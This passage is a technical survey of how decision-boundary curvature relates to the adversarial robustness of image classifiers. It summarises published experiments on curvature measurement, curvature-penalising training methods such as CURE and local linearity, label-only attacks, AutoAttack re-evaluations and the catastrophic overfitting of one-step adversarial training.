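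Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016) analyse flat decision boundaries in *Robustness of classifiers*. A random direction in d dimensions typically has a component of only about 1/√d along the boundary's normal, so random noise must be about √d times as long as the smallest adversarial change to cross the boundary. For a 32 by 32 colour image, which has 3,072 inputs, this factor is about 55. The factor varies widely between directions and exceeds 82 for half of them, even if the noise may be either added or subtracted.

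They also consider an attacker who can choose the best change within a random m-dimensional subspace. The factor is then √(d/m). With 1% of the dimensions, the attacker needs a change about 10 times the minimum, which may still be hard to see. In one demonstration, they fooled a network by hiding many faint copies of the words "NIPS", "SPAIN" and "2016" in a photograph.

For curved boundaries, the theorem requires

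κr ≤ (0.2/ζ₂) · (m/d)

Here r is the robust radius, and 1/κ is the radius of the largest ball that fits against the boundary on either side, even where the boundary bends most. The factor ζ₂ is close to 1 for large m. When m is 1% of d, the boundary's radius of curvature must be at least 500 times the robust radius.

The condition is so strict because noise must cover a distance of r√d to reach a flat boundary. Over that distance, curvature κ moves the boundary by about ½κdr², which must be small compared with r. For a single random direction, ζ₂ is also very large. For the theorem to hold with 80% probability for a two-class classifier of 32 by 32 colour images, the radius of curvature must be about 17 million times the robust radius. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so real networks may follow the √d rule without meeting it.

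Measurements fit the rule well. When the attacker could use 1% of the dimensions, the required change averaged 1.10 times the predicted size for LeNet on CIFAR-10 and 1.04 times for a much larger ImageNet network. Fawzi and colleagues did not report this ratio for single random directions or calculate the curvature in the theorem. In the two-dimensional slices they plotted, the boundary looked nearly flat except where the regions of several classes met.

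### Which directions curve

In *Classification regions of deep neural networks*, Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2017) measured the principal curvatures of two CIFAR-10 networks' decision boundaries at the points nearest to 1,000 images. Most were close to zero, and among the rest, negative curvatures outweighed positive ones. The choice of points may explain part of this imbalance, because at a distance r from the image, the nearest boundary point can have a positive curvature of at most 1/r, but this limit doesn't apply to negative curvature.

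The strongly curved directions were similar from image to image. The researchers collected the 200 most important directions from 100 training images and measured how much of various image changes lay in the subspace spanned by those directions. For random noise, the component in this subspace was 0.25 times the length of the whole change, as expected for 200 of 3,072 dimensions. For adversarial changes, it was 0.64 times the length for one network and 0.60 for the other. About 40% of an adversarial change's squared length therefore lay in 6.5% of the dimensions. The networks were also much more sensitive to noise inside the subspace than to noise outside it.

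Jetley, Lord and Torr (2018), in *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Adversaries?*, found that networks rely on these same strongly curved directions to classify ordinary images. They measured accuracy after projecting each image onto a chosen subspace. In many cases, a relatively small number of strongly curved directions preserved most of the accuracy, whether the curvature was positive or negative. The flattest directions contributed very little to accuracy.

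A defence that discards the curved directions therefore also discards information that the network uses. Jetley and colleagues illustrate this by shrinking ImageNet images from 227 to 100 pixels a side and enlarging them again before classification, which reduced accuracy from 57.75% to 48.10%. They also tested this resizing against adversarial changes computed on the original network with DeepFool, an attack that repeatedly steps to where a linear approximation places the boundary. Resizing reduced the attack's success rate from 100% to 41.65%, but making the same changes ten times larger raised it to 88.30%. The norm of these larger changes was still only about 1.5% of the norm of an average image.

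This work also weakens the case that curvature itself causes the vulnerability. Jetley and colleagues recovered essentially the same directions from DeepFool perturbations, which depend only on gradients. Along these directions, the class scores were roughly symmetric curves, so a direction with high curvature also had a steep slope a short distance away. Selecting directions by curvature therefore also selects them by slope. In a linear classifier, the direction that determines the class has no curvature.

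### Correcting the formula

Paiton and colleagues tested earlier curvature formulas on spheres of radius R, where every principal curvature should be 1/R. One formula, from a 2019 thesis by Moosavi-Dezfooli, produced an average error of about 150,000 for a ten-dimensional sphere whose true curvature was 0.1. As printed, it removes the gradient direction from the Hessian with the matrix I − ∇f∇fᵀ, which works only if the gradient has length 1. Fawzi and colleagues printed the same matrix in 2017. Paiton and colleagues concede that earlier researchers may still have calculated correct values in practice.

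They also reject a 2016 formula by Poole and colleagues that does rescale the gradient to length 1, but this criticism matters less. In the sphere tests, the formula's average error in n dimensions was always 1/(nR), which is exactly the error from n − 1 correct curvatures and one extra zero for the gradient direction. With 3,072 inputs, one extra zero hardly affects the overall result.

### Boundaries before and after adversarial training

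Paiton and colleagues then compared an ordinary CIFAR-10 network with one of the same architecture trained on adversarial examples of L2 size up to 0.5. They measured distances to the decision boundary for 100 test images, ten per class, that both networks classified correctly. For each image they searched for the nearest boundary point, then for the nearest one in a direction perpendicular to the first, and so on until they had 50 perpendicular directions. They measured curvature for 50 of the images, in ten directions each.

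The table gives the number of images, out of 100, for which the search found a boundary within a given L2 distance, calculated from the reported accuracies.

| Distance | Ordinary, first direction | Ordinary, tenth direction | Adversarially trained, first direction | Adversarially trained, tenth direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 46 | 12 | 5 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 98 | 89 | 12 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 100 | 100 | 28 | 4 |
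| 1 | 100 | 100 | 60 | 19 |
| 2 | 100 | 100 | 97 | 81 |

Adversarial training moved the boundary several times further away. The search can miss closer points, so the true counts may be higher, but these misses are unlikely to explain such a large gap.

The tenth direction is also evidence against a purely linear account. A linear classifier with ten classes has nine flat boundaries around each image, so this search could find at most nine perpendicular directions that reach a boundary. In the ordinary network, the search found 50 directions for every image, and the tenth reached a boundary within 0.25 for 89 images, so the boundaries must bend.

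The adversarially trained network had much flatter boundaries than the ordinary one in the directions found by the search. The difference was smaller in random directions, which were fairly flat in both networks. In the ordinary network, the average curvature near the images tended to be negative, as Fawzi and colleagues had found. A more limited test on a larger architecture gave similar results. Paiton and colleagues trained only one network of each kind on CIFAR-10, but MNIST networks trained from five random starting points varied little.

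These results show that flatter boundaries and larger distances occur together, but not that one causes the other. Adversarial training changes the features a network uses, its slopes and its accuracy as well as its curvature. Geometry also links distance and curvature. Enlarging a boundary eightfold around an image would multiply its distance from the image by eight and divide its curvature by eight, without changing its shape. Comparing the product of curvature and distance would remove this effect. The next section covers experiments that penalise curvature during training, which test the causal claim more directly.

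### Attacks that use only the predicted label

Flat boundaries help an attacker who can see only the predicted class and so has no scores or gradients. Sun (2025), in *Curvature Dynamic Black-box Attack*, describes a family of such attacks and adds one that allows for curvature. The attacker starts with an image that the classifier already assigns to another class and moves it towards the original until it reaches the boundary. The next steps are:

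1. Add small random changes to the boundary point and ask for the label each time. Add up the changes that give a wrong class and subtract those that give the correct one. The result points roughly along the boundary's normal.
2. Take the plane that contains the original image, the boundary point and this estimated normal, and search it for a closer boundary point.
3. Repeat from the new point.

If the boundary is a straight line in that plane, its closest point to the original is where a perpendicular from the original meets it. The attacker doesn't know the line's angle, but the closest point always lies on the circle whose diameter runs from the original to the current boundary point, because the angle in a semicircle is a right angle. An attack called CGBA searches along half of this circle. If it finds a crossing at 60° from the direction of the current boundary point, the size of the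 change is halved.

On a curved boundary, the crossing may not be the closest point. Sun's attack then considers all circles that pass through the old and new boundary points. The closest points on these circles form another curve, which the attacker follows to the boundary. The point where they meet gives a smaller change and an estimate of the curvature.

Sun tested the attack on an ordinary ImageNet network with 100 pairs of images, aiming for a particular wrong class. After 1,000 queries, the average L2 change was 62.78, compared with 89.05 for the semicircle method. However, a version of CGBA that searches along a straight line reached 63.91, so using the estimated curvature improved on the best earlier result by less than 2%. The estimates of the normals are also rough. On CIFAR-10, those made from 10 to 40 queries were off by about 38 to 48 degrees within the search plane.

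Sun also used the method to compare classifiers and found lower estimated curvature in robustly trained ones. For changes with an L2 norm of 1 to 2 on CIFAR-10, the average logarithm of the estimated curvature was −0.63 for an ordinary network and between −3.32 and −1.64 for seven robustly trained networks. Curvature didn't always fall as robustness rose, since the most robust network, with 83.68% accuracy under attack, had a slightly more curved boundary than one with 78.80%. The estimate also has no sign, so it can't distinguish a boundary that wraps around the image from one that bends away.

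Sun warns against treating curvature as a measure of how well an attack will do. Boundaries were flatter for untargeted attacks, which accept any wrong class, than for targeted attacks, which aim for a particular one. Most attacks also found small perturbations faster when untargeted. A flat boundary makes the geometric search more accurate, but having several wrong classes to choose from also gives the attacker more boundaries to reach.

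## Training networks to have low curvature

Paiton and colleagues found that flat boundaries and robustness are correlated. To test whether flatness causes robustness, researchers can lower a network's curvature during training, without showing it adversarial examples, and then attack it. If low curvature causes robustness, such a network should withstand strong attacks about as well as an adversarially trained one.

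### Adversarial training and the shape of the loss

Ordinary training minimises the average loss on the training images. Adversarial training minimises the average of the worst loss within the attacker's budget:

minimise over the weights: average over (x, y) of [ maximum of L(x + δ, y) over all ‖δ‖ ≤ ε ]

The inner maximisation looks for an adversarial example, and the outer minimisation adjusts the weights so that the network classifies it correctly. Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a large network, so training runs PGD for a few steps on each batch of images, then updates the weights to reduce the loss on the resulting images. Each PGD step requires a gradient computation, so training with ten steps takes roughly ten times as much computation as ordinary training.

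To isolate the effect of adversarial training on curvature, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues fine-tuned already trained networks on adversarial examples, for 20 passes through CIFAR-10 or 10 through SVHN. They then estimated all 3,072 eigenvalues of the loss Hessian at 100 test images. In the original networks, a few eigenvalues were large and most were close to zero. Fine-tuning sharply reduced the large ones.

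### Penalising changes in the gradient

To find out whether this drop in curvature caused the robustness, they designed a penalty that imitates it, called CURE (curvature regularisation). The natural quantity to penalise is the sum of the squared eigenvalues of H, which equals the average of ‖Hz‖² over random Gaussian directions z. But random directions mostly miss the few curved ones, so CURE uses one chosen direction per image:

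1. Compute the loss gradient at x, take the sign of each component, and scale the result to length one. This gives z, which is the FGSM direction. Earlier work had found strong curvature along the gradient.
2. Move a distance h along z and compute the gradient again at x + hz.
3. Add γ‖∇L(x + hz) − ∇L(x)‖² to the ordinary loss at x, where γ sets the weight of the penalty, and update the network's weights.

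A linear loss incurs no penalty, however steep it is. The network also never has to classify x + hz correctly, which is the main difference from adversarial training.

The table gives accuracy on unmodified images, then accuracy under PGD. The CIFAR-10 attack used 20 steps and an L∞ budget of 8/255, and the SVHN attack used 10 steps and a budget of 12/255.

| Data and network | Ordinary training | CURE | Adversarial training |
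|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 94.9%, 0.0% | 81.2%, 36.3% | 79.4%, 43.7% |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet | 94.6%, 0.0% | 83.1%, 41.4% | 87.3%, 45.8% |
| SVHN, ResNet-18 | 96.3%, 0.9% | 91.1%, 28.4% | 93%, 33% |

CURE achieves most of the robustness of adversarial training but falls 4 to 8 percentage points short in each comparison. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues took the adversarial training results from earlier papers, so differences in training conditions may explain part of the gap. They suggest that CURE may also miss effects beyond the second derivative. Gradient masking doesn't seem to explain CURE's robustness, since 100 steps of PGD lowered the WideResNet's accuracy only to 41.1%, and an attack that uses no gradients lowered it less, to 44.5%.

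### Penalising departures from a straight line

CURE compares gradients at only two points. In *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*, Qin, Martens and colleagues instead search the whole budget for the point where the linear approximation to the loss is worst:

γ(ε, x) = maximum of |L(x + δ) − L(x) − δᵀ∇L(x)| over all ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

Here γ is the size of that error, not the penalty weight in CURE. No change within the budget can raise the loss by more than |δᵀ∇L(x)| + γ(ε, x), so they penalise both parts:

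L(x) + λγ(ε, x) + μ|δ*ᵀ∇L(x)|

The linear approximation is least accurate at the change δ*, and λ and μ are weights. Finding δ* requires an inner search like PGD, but two steps were enough on ImageNet, compared with 30 for adversarial training.

CIFAR-10 networks of the same design were trained with each method and attacked with perturbations of up to 8/255. The strongest attack targeted each of the nine wrong classes in turn, using 200 steps and 20 random starts per class.

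| Training | No attack | 20 sign-gradient steps | 200 steps, any wrong class | 200 steps, each wrong class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 85.3% | 57.9% | 55.3% | 49.8% |
| CURE | 84.5% | 49.4% | 47.7% | 45.5% |
| Local linearity penalty | 86.3% | 56.4% | 55.0% | 52.8% |

Adversarial training ranks first under the two weaker attacks, but the local linearity penalty ranks first under the strongest. Between the last two columns, the adversarially trained network lost 5.5 points and the one trained with the penalty lost 2.1. Qin and colleagues take this as a hint that standard adversarial training also hides some adversarial examples from gradient attacks.

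On ImageNet, with an attack budget of 4/255, the penalty gave 47.0% accuracy under attack, compared with 39.7% for adversarial training. The test used 1,000 images and did not target each wrong class separately, because that could have taken days on 50 processors. At 16/255, both methods gave only about 6% accuracy under attack, and the penalty gave lower accuracy on unmodified images than adversarial training did (51.2% compared with 64.1%).

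The ImageNet gain came mostly from the slope term. With only the γ term, accuracy under attack was 41.3%. On CIFAR-10, training a smaller network without the slope term lowered accuracy under attack by less than two points.

### Re-testing the results

Both methods have been tested with AutoAttack, a stronger, standardised evaluation that Croce and Hein (2020) introduced in *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks*. AutoAttack runs four attacks with fixed settings and counts an image as robust only if all four fail. Two are versions of PGD that set their own step size. The third, FAB, searches for the smallest change that causes a misclassification, and the fourth, Square Attack, searches randomly without using gradients. The table compares the accuracies that the original papers reported on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 with those under AutoAttack.

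| Training method | Reported | Under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| Local linearity penalty | 52.8% | 52.8% |
| Adversarial training (Mądry and colleagues) | 47.0% | 44.0% |
| One-step adversarial training (Wong and colleagues) | 46.1% | 43.2% |
| CURE, WideResNet | 41.4% | 38.5% |
| CURE, ResNet-18 | 36.3% | 33.7% |

Under AutoAttack, CURE lost about as much robust accuracy as adversarial training did, so its reported robustness is no more overstated. The result for the local linearity penalty was the only one of 49 that AutoAttack did not lower. Thirteen of the 49 fell by more than ten percentage points, including one that fell from 66.9% to 26.9%.

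The best network in this 2020 comparison kept 59.5% accuracy under AutoAttack. *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) listed one with about 66%. By then, no network trained with either curvature penalty was near the top.

### Lowering curvature without lowering the slope

The penalties produce real robustness in these experiments, but they may change the slope as well as the curvature, so the experiments don't show that low curvature is responsible. In *Efficient Training of Low-Curvature Neural Networks*, Srinivas, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2022) separate curvature from slope with a measure they call normalised curvature, which is the largest absolute eigenvalue of the Hessian divided by the length of the gradient. Multiplying the loss by ten does not change this ratio.

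They lower it through the network's design. For a chain of one-dimensional functions, |f″/f′| is at most a sum over the layers, in which each layer contributes its own |f″/f′| times the slopes of the layers before it. A similar limit holds for real networks. One can therefore lower the total by using gently curved activation functions, which are the nonlinear units between layers, and by limiting the slopes of the linear layers. Srinivas and colleagues use the activation function

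s(x) = (1/β) · log((1 + exp(βx)) / 2)

For large β, this function is almost a ReLU, and as β approaches zero it becomes the straight line x/2. Each such layer has its own β, which is learned during training with a penalty on large values.

They compared this design with a penalty on the slope of the loss, the design and penalty combined, CURE, and adversarial training with three PGD steps. They tested the networks on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, using PGD attacks with an L2 budget of 0.1. All the networks classified 76% to 78% of unmodified images correctly.

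| Training | Average slope | Normalised curvature | Accuracy under attack | Seconds per pass through the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 19.7 | 271 | 37.6% | 100 |
| Low-curvature design | 22.0 | 70 | 39.7% | 160 |
| Slope penalty | 8.9 | 89 | 61.1% | 270 |
| Low-curvature design and slope penalty | 9.9 | 25 | 63.4% | 350 |
| CURE | 8.9 | 116 | 61.3% | 500 |
| Adversarial training | 8.0 | 64 | 64.7% | 500 |

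The low-curvature design cut normalised curvature by three quarters but raised accuracy under attack by only two points. The slope penalty raised accuracy under attack by more than 23 points, although its network was more curved than the low-curvature one. CURE produced the same slope as the slope penalty and nearly the same robustness, with higher normalised curvature. CURE may therefore work largely by reducing the slope, even though its formula doesn't penalise a steep linear loss.

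The slope penalty also lowers curvature, because part of the loss Hessian comes from the gradients of the logits, so it is hard to isolate either property completely. But the comparison between the second and third rows is difficult to explain if curvature is the main cause.

Adding the low-curvature design to the slope penalty helped more at larger budgets, gaining 0.8 points at an L2 budget of 0.05, 2.3 at 0.1 and 4.6 at 0.2. This fits the quadratic approximation, in which curvature matters more at longer distances. However, all these budgets are small compared with the 0.5 that Paiton and colleagues used in adversarial training.

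A quadratic estimate of the loss predicts a much larger benefit from the low-curvature design than the attacks showed. For slope g and normalised curvature C, the estimated greatest rise in loss within distance d is dg(1 + ½dC). With the table's averages and d = 0.1, this gives 28.6 for the ordinary network, 9.9 for the low-curvature design, 3.3 for adversarial training and 2.2 for the combined method. The estimate also ranks the combined method above adversarial training, contrary to the attack results. It assumes that the curvature at the image stays constant over the whole distance and that the slope and curvature are greatest in the same direction.

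Srinivas and colleagues repeated the comparison with a targeted PGD attack and Square Attack, both from the AutoAttack collection. Under the targeted attack, the low-curvature design alone again did only slightly better than ordinary training, scoring 23.7% against 22.1%. The combined method scored 52.5% and adversarial training 55.2%.

### Smooth activation functions

A simpler change is to replace the ReLU, whose slope jumps from 0 to 1 at zero, with a smooth function. *Smooth Adversarial Training* (Xie, Tan and colleagues, 2020) did this for an ImageNet network trained on one-step attacks with a budget of 4/255. Accuracy under 200-step PGD rose from 33.0% with ReLU to 42.3% with SiLU, a smooth function. Accuracy on unmodified images rose by 0.9 points, and training took no more computation.

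Much of this kind of gain comes from better gradients during training. In one experiment, Xie and colleagues kept ReLU for computing the network's outputs but used the derivative of a smooth function, softplus, whenever they needed a gradient:

- Using the smooth derivative only to compute the training attacks raised accuracy under PGD from 33.0% to 34.5%.
- Using it only to update the weights gave 35.8%.
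- Using it for both gave 36.9%.

The finished networks still contained only ReLUs, so they were mathematically no smoother than the original. Using softplus for the outputs as well gave 38.7%. About two thirds of softplus's benefit therefore came from how the network learned rather than from the smoothness of the finished function.

The advantage may depend on a weak training attack. *Low Curvature Activations Reduce Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (Singla, Singla and colleagues, 2021) used ten PGD steps during training on CIFAR-10. Its best SiLU network reached 49.4% accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack, compared with 51.1% for its best ReLU network. The two studies also used different data and budgets, so the number of steps may not be the only reason their results differ.

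### How one-step training can create curvature

Adversarial training is slow because of its inner steps, and using only one or two would make it faster. Qin and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 networks with different numbers of steps and then tested each against their strongest attack, again with perturbations of up to 8/255.

| PGD steps during training | Accuracy, no attack | Accuracy, strongest attack |
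|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84.4% | 0.0% |
| 2 | 83.7% | 0.0% |
| 4 | 87.7% | 45.9% |
| 8 | 87.2% | 46.0% |
| 16 | 86.8% | 46.1% |

Accuracy without an attack does not reveal the failure, and accuracy under a one-step attack can be very high despite it. Tramèr and colleagues' ImageNet network, which had a sharply curved loss, had the same weakness.

One-step training encourages this curvature because a network can lower its training loss by bending the function between the image and the point where FGSM lands, without moving the decision boundary farther from the image. Suppose the loss along the FGSM direction rises from 0 at the image to 1 at a distance of ε/2, then falls back to 0 at ε. FGSM follows the gradient at the image for a single step of size ε and lands where the loss is 0, so training has no error to correct. An attack with steps of ε/4 reaches the peak on its second step.

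The collapse, which Wong, Rice and Kolter named catastrophic overfitting in 2020, can happen suddenly. They saw accuracy under PGD drop to almost zero within a single pass through the training data. They made one-step training workable by starting each attack from a random point within the budget and stopping training when accuracy under PGD began to collapse. Their network was truly robust, with 43.2% accuracy under AutoAttack, less than one point below that of Mądry and colleagues. Xie and colleagues also used random starts.

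Random starts reduce the risk but don't remove the incentive. In the same year, Andriushchenko and Flammarion proposed a penalty on the curvature itself, called gradient alignment:

1 − cos(∇L(x), ∇L(x + η))

The change η is random within the budget, and the cosine compares the directions of the two gradients. In the example above, the gradient reverses halfway along the path. At a random point on the far side, the gradient has a cosine of −1 with the gradient at the image, so the penalty takes its maximum value of 2. Unlike CURE, this penalty ignores the size of the gradients, so a network can't reduce it just by shrinking them. The penalty allows one-step training to work at larger budgets.

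The local linearity penalty gives a similar benefit. When Qin and colleagues used it in place of adversarial examples, with two inner steps and no slope term, the network kept 44.5% accuracy under their strongest attack, compared with 0% for adversarial training with two steps. With only one inner step, the penalty also failed, and accuracy fell to 1.6%. Low curvature is therefore useful when training uses little compute, because it stops the network from learning to defeat the weak attack instead of becoming robust.

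### Flatness in the weights

Some training methods are designed to find flat minima, where small changes to the network's weights barely raise the loss. This flatness concerns the Hessian with respect to the weights, rather than with respect to the input as in the rest of this section. The two are related because, in a linear layer, changing the input x to x + δ has the same effect on the output as some change to the weights.

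Walter, Adilova and colleagues (2025) turn this observation into a bound in *When Flatness Does (Not) Guarantee Adversarial Robustness*. They divide the network into a feature extractor and a final layer, and show that flatness in the final layer's weights limits how far the loss can rise near an input. But this flatness guarantees very little if the features change quickly with the input. They don't offer the bound as a practical certificate of robustness.

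For one input, their measure of sharpness, the opposite of flatness, is

κ = ‖w‖² · Σ pⱼ(1 − pⱼ) · ‖φ‖²

where w contains the final layer's weights, φ the features and pⱼ the predicted probabilities. The middle factor is close to zero whenever the network is confident, whether or not it is right.

Suppose two classes have logits that differ by 2, so the middle factor is 0.21. Multiplying the final weights by 10 makes the logits differ by 20, and the factor falls to 4 × 10⁻⁹. Although ‖w‖² grows a hundredfold, κ falls by a factor of about 500,000. The predicted class and robust radius of every input stay the same.

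Walter and colleagues used this rescaling to control flatness in their experiments. With larger weights, the loss stayed almost constant along an attack's path and then rose abruptly. They interpret the flat stretch as local robustness. It is robustness in the sense that the loss changes little, but the rescaling can't have moved the point where the class changes.

Their other experiment, which doesn't depend on rescaling, measured sharpness at each step of ten-step PGD attacks on CIFAR-10. Sharpness rose to a peak near the decision boundary, then fell almost to zero while the loss stayed high. The attacks had ended in broad, flat regions where the network was confidently wrong, so low sharpness at a point doesn't imply that the network classifies it correctly.

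Flat weights may still lower input curvature indirectly. Mehrpanah, Gamba and Azizpour (2026), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization*, argue that higher learning rates lead to flatter weights and hence lower input curvature. Their proof assumes that training has nearly converged and that a certain ratio of features, weights and gradients doesn't fall as the learning rate rises. This agrees with Zimmer and Karame's finding that lower learning rates produced more curved networks. However, Mehrpanah and colleagues tested the stability of attributions, which are explanations of which pixels influenced a prediction, and a network with stable attributions can still be easy to fool.

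### Computation, accuracy and underfitting

The claimed savings in computation depend on which version of adversarial training is used for comparison. CURE needs two gradient computations per update, while strong adversarial training needs about ten. But in the timings by Srinivas and colleagues, CURE took as long as adversarial training with three steps. The local linearity penalty cut training on ImageNet from 36 hours to 7 on the same 128 processors, mainly because it replaced 30 inner steps with two. *Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions* (2026) proposes saving computation by searching for training attacks only in the few directions that matter most for each input. It also warns that limiting every layer separately restricts a network more than robustness requires, which leaves it less able to fit the data.

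Restricting a network too much leads to underfitting. A classifier that gives every image the same label has no slope, no curvature and no adversarial examples, but on CIFAR-10 it is right only 10% of the time. Milder underfitting is harder to notice. Singla and colleagues compared activation functions in adversarially trained networks. The results below list the smooth functions from highest to lowest curvature, with ReLU for reference. All figures are accuracies under PGD on CIFAR-10.

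| Activation function | Training images, end of training | Test images, end of training | Test images, best stopping point |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiSHT | 92.3% | 47.2% | 50.3% |
| GELU | 65.5% | 49.3% | 50.2% |
| SiLU | 56.2% | 48.9% | 49.4% |
| ReLU | 82.5% | 49.3% | 51.1% |

Low curvature narrowed the gap between training and test accuracy from 45 points with LiSHT to 7 with SiLU. It did so by lowering training accuracy, while test accuracy hardly changed. On CIFAR-100, SiLU had higher test accuracy than ReLU at the end of training (24.3% against 18.8%), but stopping the ReLU network's training early gave 25.9%. A gently curved activation function therefore has much the same effect as stopping training at the right time.

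How much curvature a network needs depends on the data. Poschl (2025), in *The Curvature Rate λ*, measures how quickly a network's input derivatives grow from one order to the next. If each derivative is twice as large as the one before, the rate is log 2. Accurate networks had rates of about 2 on the two-moons problem and about −3 on MNIST. In MNIST experiments with 20% of the training labels wrong, a strong penalty on the first derivative alone lowered the rate to −5.5 and accuracy to 89.4%. With an equally strong penalty on the second derivative alone, the rate stayed at about −3 and accuracy at 95.4%. Poschl didn't attack these networks, so the experiment shows where flattening starts to reduce accuracy, but not whether the flatter networks were more robust.
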